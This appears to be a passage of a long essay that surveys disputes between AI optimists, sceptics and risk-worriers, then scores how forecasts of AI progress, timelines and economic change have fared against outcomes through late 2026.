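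Alexander brought up Madden to criticise "Know Thy Futurist", an essay by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil in Boston Review. O'Neil sorts futurists by whether they are hopeful or worried and whether they believe in the singularity, when technology advances too fast for anyone to predict what follows. She says the differences between the four groups reveal their values, audiences and what they are selling. According to e-flux Conversations' *Know Thy Futurist*, she finds that the optimists tend to be rich, white and male, while sceptics and pessimists tend to come from marginalised groups. In O'Neil's view, people choose futures to suit their emotions and interests, and those who talk about superintelligence mostly don't suffer from the algorithms that already decide who gets a loan or a job. She concludes that the public should worry about those algorithms.

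Alexander mainly complains that O'Neil never gives a reason to think that a singularity will or won't happen. He also thinks she misunderstands the term, since her examples include ordinary medical progress. The five technologies that, in her view, people can worry about without being privileged are all biased algorithms. Alexander also denies that people concerned about superintelligence and people concerned about algorithmic bias are enemies. People chiefly interested in superintelligence organised the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, but they invited leading experts on algorithmic bias, and the participants signed principles that called for work on both problems.

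His fifth objection is to O'Neil's claim that, for the average person, a singularity would be no different from a world in which automated decisions already secretly put them on the losing side. Alexander replies that the average person would notice being dead. Taken literally, O'Neil's claim is an extreme form of the level zero view, in which even a change that ends human control makes no practical difference. A kinder reading is that people who already have no say over the decisions that shape their lives have less to lose than those who do. This point about fairness would matter even if AI were about to transform everything, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

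People on every side of the dispute explain away their opponents' views in this way. Andreessen has called the pessimists naive ideologues, or executives who want regulation to protect them from competitors. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the optimism to an ideology they consider friendly to eugenics. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, has attributed the difference to mood and said that he is "mildly depressed". In May 2026 LeCun told people not to listen to chief executives who warn of mass unemployment, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Fortune, 2026).

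LeCun's advice is sensible, but it doesn't apply to Hinton, because he left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. It also doesn't apply to arguments that others can check for themselves.

### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove its case, people often argue about which side has the burden of proof. DeBoer wants extraordinary evidence from anyone who says that we live in extraordinary times. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, asks people who worry about AI for a more convincing case and thinks they are too ready to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain danger. On the podcast, he also challenged them to produce a mathematical model of how AI would cause a catastrophe. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* links to a betting market on whether anyone would do so by October 2023. The market would pay out only if Cowen,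 who had set the challenge, publicly agreed that someone had met it.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine the burden of proof in more detail. They leave aside whether AI will do good or harm and ask only whether it will transform society. They call people who think so transformationalists and people who doubt it skeptics, and they divide both camps by how much each person claims to know:

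| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is inevitable (Ray Kurzweil) | Transformation is likely, if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Nick Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead, or nobody should give such predictions priority (the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden) | Long-run prediction is possible, but growth will level off (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

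According to Fisher and Severini, someone who expects human-level AI soon has to defend three claims: that intelligence can exist without a biological body and people could recognise it, that history follows a similar pattern over very long periods, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. A strong transformationalist has to be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini think requires something closer to faith than to science. They also think the evidence for the weaker position is less independent than it looks, because about 68% of respondents to the expert surveys Bostrom relied on came from conferences run by the surveys' creators.

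They are right about certainty. Suppose that someone gives each claim a 70% chance and treats the three as independent. The chance that all of them are true is then

$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

That is far from inevitable, but people can worry about a catastrophe without thinking it is inevitable. Alexander also put the chance of extinction at about a third, which few people would call small.

Two of the three claims are also stronger than the conclusion requires. A system that could do a scientist's work would change society whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent. And technology needn't advance exponentially to reach human-level AI, since steady progress would also get there, but later. There is evidence for the doubt about exponential progress, however. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so that the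 number of researchers must double in that time to keep discoveries coming at the same rate. This would slow AI progress too, unless AI systems could do the extra research.

The level zero futurist doesn't fit anywhere in the table, being skeptical about AI but sharing Kurzweil's confidence about distant decades. Someone who believes that nobody can predict the technology of 2050 can't consistently predict that it will leave society unchanged. The economist Daron Acemoglu, also a strong skeptic, is more consistent because he limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. Forecasts that growth will level off can also fail. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

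Karnofsky asks why continuity should be the default. If growth can't continue indefinitely at its present rate, level zero futurists have to argue for their view like anyone else, though the limit on growth is too distant to put the whole burden of proof on them.

Alexander thinks "no evidence" causes confusion here because people use it in two senses. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus passed between humans. They meant that nobody had studied the question, but the public thought they meant that the virus didn't spread that way. Without proof, he says, people have to make a best guess, and a guess of "almost certainly not" needs reasons too.

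A burden of proof makes more sense for actions than for beliefs. A precaution is worth taking if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If a disaster has probability $p$ and would cost $L$, and the precaution costs $C$ and removes a share $r$ of the risk, then it is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of a million units. A research programme that costs 100 units and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. A long halt to AI development that costs 50,000 units and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. A person can therefore reasonably demand strong evidence for a halt but very little for research. Cowen's position is close to this, since he funds alignment work and opposes a pause. A weakness of the formula is that if the loss $L$ is large enough,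 as many people think it is for extinction, almost any precaution seems justified, including those that create dangers of their own. Cowen thinks a halt would create such dangers, because AI could help with other threats to humanity's survival.

### Doubts that don't need the level zero view

Many people accept that AI will change the world a great deal but doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects doubts of all kinds, largely from the 2010s and early 2020s. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the doubts by the type of mistake they think each one involves, so the collection is not neutral, but it shows how varied the reasons are.

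**People will be able to control AI.** LeCun told the BBC that AI would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence, though this might take decades. According to Digital Trends, he isn't worried because even a very advanced system will run in a data centre with an off switch, and people who realise that a system isn't safe can simply not build it. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he still thinks fears of extinction are wrong, and that he considers them "extremely destructive", partly because they are making some high-school students depressed. That is a reason to be careful when talking to teenagers, but it has no bearing on whether the fears are correct. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control.

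The survey quotes a more cautious version from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who in 2019 put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%. That estimate doesn't dismiss the risk, since it leaves about a 10% chance of things going badly. Shah expected AI systems to fail in small ways before catastrophic ones, giving people time to learn. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast the systems will improve or how they will fail. Whether Shah is right depends on whether small failures give useful warning of large ones, and expecting the world to stay the same doesn't help to answer that.

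One argument for dismissing AI risk is that dangerous AI is far off. Some researchers in the survey thought superintelligence was hundreds of years away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned against confusing progress in one part of AI with the much harder task of building a machine with a will of its own. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety measures for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. A common joke was that worrying about dangerous AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey quotes the reply that companies are already spending heavily to build such systems, so a better comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

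Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, still thinks that forecasts of imminent human-level AI have been very wrong. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who warned that such AI was close wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. Fisher and Severini have a related fear, that companies and governments will race to build whatever they believe is inevitable.

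Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2150 and a level zero futurist will make similar predictions about catastrophe in 2050, but they differ in what would change their minds. Faster AI progress should lead the first person to expect it sooner, but makes no difference to someone who has ruled out dangerous AI altogether. The reply that preparations may take a long time also works only against the first person, who agrees that there is something to prepare for.

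**Other harms matter more.** O'Neil's concern about biased algorithms is an example of this argument, if it is separated from her remarks about futurists. In 2024 Acemoglu argued that human misuse of AI was a more immediate risk than superintelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that society doesn't have to choose between these concerns, and the Asilomar conference gives that answer some support. But legislators' time and research money are limited, so society sometimes does have to choose. Setting priorities still requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and anyone who leaves that out because they are sure the world will go on as before is relying on the level zero view.

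### Expecting transformation without alarm

Rejecting the level zero view doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Kurzweil expects more change than almost anyone. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve, but that as one levels off, a new one takes over and rises more steeply, so overall progress stays exponential. He expects humans and machines to merge by the mid-2040s, and intelligence to then spread from Earth until it fills the universe. O'Neil's essay uses him as an example of people who believe in the singularity and aren't worried about it.

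Many others share his view. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that the future would be "unimaginably great". LeCun predicts a new renaissance, and Andreessen thinks AI can improve everything people care about. Cowen expects AI to cause as much upheaval as the printing press did, but thinks the gains will outweigh the losses.

To argue that the transformation will be catastrophic, one must also argue that AI systems could come to pursue goals that people don't share, or that people will use them to do enormous harm, and that nobody will stop it in time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concluded from expert surveys that human-level AI would probably arrive by the middle of the century and might soon be followed by something far more capable. His forecast is close to Kurzweil's for the 2040s, but Kurzweil calls the arrival of such a system our destiny, while most of Bostrom's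 book is about how it might behave and threaten humanity.

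## How forecasts of little change in AI have fared

Since 2020, many forecasters have given numbers and dates for AI progress, which makes disputes about the burden of proof matter less. Enough of these forecasts have come due to check who was closest. People who expected little change in what AI systems can do have mostly been wrong, sometimes by a huge margin. Much of what was predicted for 2025 by those expecting extremely fast progress was also wrong, because they expected it too early.

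### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a contest the institute held from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had proven records of accuracy, and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI.

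By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
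| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By 2022, no AI had reached gold level at the olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A strict no-change forecast would therefore have given this result a probability of zero, which scores 1, the worst possible score, under IARPA's scoring rule. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores about 0.95, the experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84, and a 50% guess scores 0.25.

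Taken together, the four results seem to favour the experts overwhelmingly. If they were independent, one could multiply the ratios of the two groups' probabilities:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3} \times \frac{25}{7.2} \times \frac{43.5}{20.1} \times \frac{8.6}{2.3} \approx 65$$

But better language models raised all four scores at once. If we count the four results as a single surprise, it was only about two to four times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters also expected AI to improve, though more slowly than it did, so they were not level zero futurists.

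On the 38 questions overall, no-change forecasts did well. Individual participants did not beat either an algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend-extending one.

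The participants expected more progress in climate technology than occurred. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The same people had underestimated progress in AI, so a general rule to expect less change, or to expect more, would have improved some of their forecasts and worsened others.

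### Test scores and unsolved problems

No-change forecasts have been much further off since the tournament's review. In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, added a very hard fourth tier to its mathematics test FrontierMath. The best score at launch was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

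A no-change forecast would have been 5%. The test was new, so a trend forecaster had almost no earlier scores to extend. Assuming the best model at the end of 2022 would have scored zero, a straight line from there gives about 7% for September 2026. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, so a no-change forecast of this score will be nearly perfect from now on, but only because the score has no room left to rise.

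The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many tests into one scale and doesn't run out in this way. By Epoch's estimate, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. It reached 174 in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives 149 for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Adding 14 points a year to that gives about 171 for November 2026, three points below the actual score.

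That forecast benefits from hindsight, because Epoch calculated the rate in September 2026. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and scored 127. Someone who extended the earlier trend of about 7 points a year from there would have predicted a score of 144. They would have predicted little more than a third of the rise, and someone who forecast no change would have predicted none of it.

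In mathematical research, forecasting no change and extending the past rate of progress were almost equally inaccurate. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, when the average was below one a year and the best year had four. Someone who expected no change would have predicted zero for those six months, and someone who extended the old rate would have predicted zero or one.

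On a longer list of 300 problems, people working without AI solved seven in 2026, while AI systems, alone or with people, solved 88, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). AI systems still can't solve every problem they are given. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined a batch of results that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372, or 9%, of which 63% were full solutions. But each took only about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

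### A flat line that broke

A no-change forecast would have worked for years on another measure of AI progress, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's internal code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

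Over the nine months to November 2026, the new rate amounts to a fall of about 0.117. The old trend would have predicted 0.017, and a no-change forecast zero. The trend forecast's skill score, measured against no change, is

$$1 - \frac{0.117 - 0.017}{0.117} \approx 0.15$$

so extending the trend was barely better than assuming that nothing would happen.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, before the break, the loss had hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During those years, developers improved their models mainly in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Epoch's index. Someone who watched only the loss might have wrongly concluded that AI's capabilities had stalled.

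It is unclear whether the new rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, much of the drop is a one-off catch-up that forecasters shouldn't extrapolate. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests in a research note that the loss broke its trend while capability indexes did not because models differ in how well they use a longer output. Data from other companies should help, and in December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve too.

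The simple forecasts and the outcomes compare as follows:

| Measure | Period | No change | Old trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best score | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% | About 7% | 97.6% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, from GPT-4o | May 2024 to November 2026 | 127 | About 144 | 174 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, from o3 | April 2025 to November 2026 | 149 | About 171 | 174 |
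| Top 100 open problems solved | Six months to early December 2026 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 32 |
| Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | February to November 2026 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.117 |

Most of these measures cover work that a computer can check, the kind that reinforcement learning improves most easily. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasts of little change in AI's judgment may therefore have fared better than the table suggests, but few old scores exist to check this.

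### Forecasts that expected too much

The best-documented forecasts of rapid change come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the group's members, found that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, when they had more data.

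One of the clearest misses in AI 2027 concerned SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The best score was 72% when the scenario was written. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. A no-change forecast would have missed by 2.5 points, while AI 2027 missed by 10.5. This gives it a skill score of −3.2, where a negative score means a forecast did worse than assuming no change. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, so a no-change forecast of 72% was nine points too low. Respondents to a separate survey had expected 88%, which was seven points too high.

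The scenario's revenue forecast was more accurate. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario, while respondents to the same survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to correct their chart of the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. That length grew about as fast as in a central run of their model, but only about two-thirds as fast as in the erroneous curve they had published.

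METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly convincing. Such progress could have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks half of the time by August, but that didn't happen. Still, the length of task that AI could complete half of the time was doubling every 135 days, compared with every 210 days historically. At the faster rate, it would grow about 6.5-fold in a year, whereas the old trend implied 3.3-fold growth and a no-change forecast implied none. On a logarithmic scale, the trend forecast has a skill score of about 0.64 relative to the no-change forecast.

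For 2025, forecasters who extended trends were often the most accurate. Some people who expected a sudden jump did worse than a no-change forecast over a few months, but over a year or more the no-change forecast usually did worse.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI automates all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, put his median date for full coding automation in late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland put his in the early 2030s.

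The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They cited faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete and the quality of a new Claude model. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made the dates slightly earlier still.

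The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the change is larger than the difference in dates. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

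The November revision followed METR's estimate that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the people known for predicting rapid change overestimated progress in 2025 but underestimated it in 2026.

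That condition is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's range for the overall speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). nostalgebraist also has a less dramatic explanation. The pace of OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and the pace of Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributed the first doubling to AI doing research, since the systems of 2024 weren't good enough. If the second had the same cause, Anthropic was catching up on a method, and there is less reason to expect another doubling.

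Two groups revised their dates in the same month, but this may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because both could have been reacting to the same news. The revisions do show how sensitive these forecasts are, since one group's expected date for automating AI research moved by years in each direction within twenty months.

### Forecasts not yet due

None of those dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the forecasts were right. The same goes for the forecast by Lifland and colleagues that AI has a 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) put the chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

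Some questions in the 2022 tournament are due to resolve in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes his bet with Karnofsky, which runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Ignoring interest, Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of such a year is one in six. A fourfold rise in twenty years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier twenty-year period. A level zero futurist should take Caplan's side, but so should many people who expect AI to matter as much as electricity did.

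### DeBoer's wager

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, who thinks we should assume that we live in ordinary times, offered Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would stay normal for three years. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes the stake as $5,000. DeBoer chose economic measures because people can check them, unlike terms such as "the Singularity", as Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes him explaining. He would win only if all seventeen of his conditions held on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* sets them out:

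| Subject | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Work | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force; no official occupational category has lost half or more of its jobs |
| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; labour productivity outside farming has not grown more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years |
| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year |
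| Companies | The median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services is down by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by at most 45%; real median pay in computing and mathematical jobs is down by at most 60%; graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education |
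| Inequality | The Gini coefficient is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean |

Alexander doesn't seem to have accepted the bet. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that he "balked". People on Manifold, a prediction site, are betting on who would have won if he had agreed.

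The deadline is more than two years away, and most of the conditions apply only on that day. DeBoer would lose early if productivity grew by more than 8% in a single year. So far, employment has stayed well within his limits. Even the 11% fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in the most exposed jobs is much smaller than the falls he allows for.

In February 2026, Manifold's users put deBoer's chance of winning at 61%. A companion market that spring gave separate odds for each condition, including 86% for GDP, 85% for the group of five professions, 78% for productivity and 71% for the occupational categories. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting just these four would be 40%. The 61% is well above that and not far below the odds of the least likely condition, which are the upper limit for the overall chance. The traders evidently think the conditions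 would fail together, since an upheaval large enough to break one would probably break several.

That condition is also the vaguest. The official statistics include both broad and very narrow categories, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. One trader suggested that interpreters and translators could lose half of their jobs from the spread of existing AI alone. DeBoer could therefore lose even if hardly anyone outside a small occupation noticed a change. *zeshen's Shortform* agrees with deBoer about every condition except this one, for the same reason.

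DeBoer could also win in an economy that is far from normal. GDP could grow 10% a year for three years and stay within his limit, since $1.1^3 \approx 1.33$, and an economy growing at that rate doubles in a little over seven years. Wide limits make sense for a bet against an "apocalypse", and they are a fair answer to anyone who expects half of all jobs to vanish by 2029. But someone making the same bet about electricity would have won in almost any three years of its spread, so a win for deBoer would be no evidence for the level zero view over the view that AI will change society slowly.

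### What the record can test

Forecasts of AI capability are the easiest to test because their outcomes are known within months, they concern numbers that both sides accept, and there are enough of them that luck matters less. The evidence against forecasts that AI capabilities will stay the same is strong, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

Forecasts of social change are harder to score because it happens slowly and has causes other than AI, such as interest rates. The rival views also predict much the same thing for the next few years, as Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team found when they compared forecasts. A forecast made in 2022 that most people would still have jobs and elect their governments in 2026 was correct, but nearly everyone would have made it.

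The record is almost useless for judging forecasts of AI catastrophe. Suppose one person thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.1%. The first would have put the probability of four years without a catastrophe at $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$, and the second at $0.999^4 \approx 0.996$. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the first a 49% chance of being right, down from 50%.

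In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were on the questions that came due and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100, so accuracy on the first doesn't show whose forecasts to trust on the second. The superforecasters' larger mistakes about AI are a reason to trust them less about next year's AI test scores, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction.
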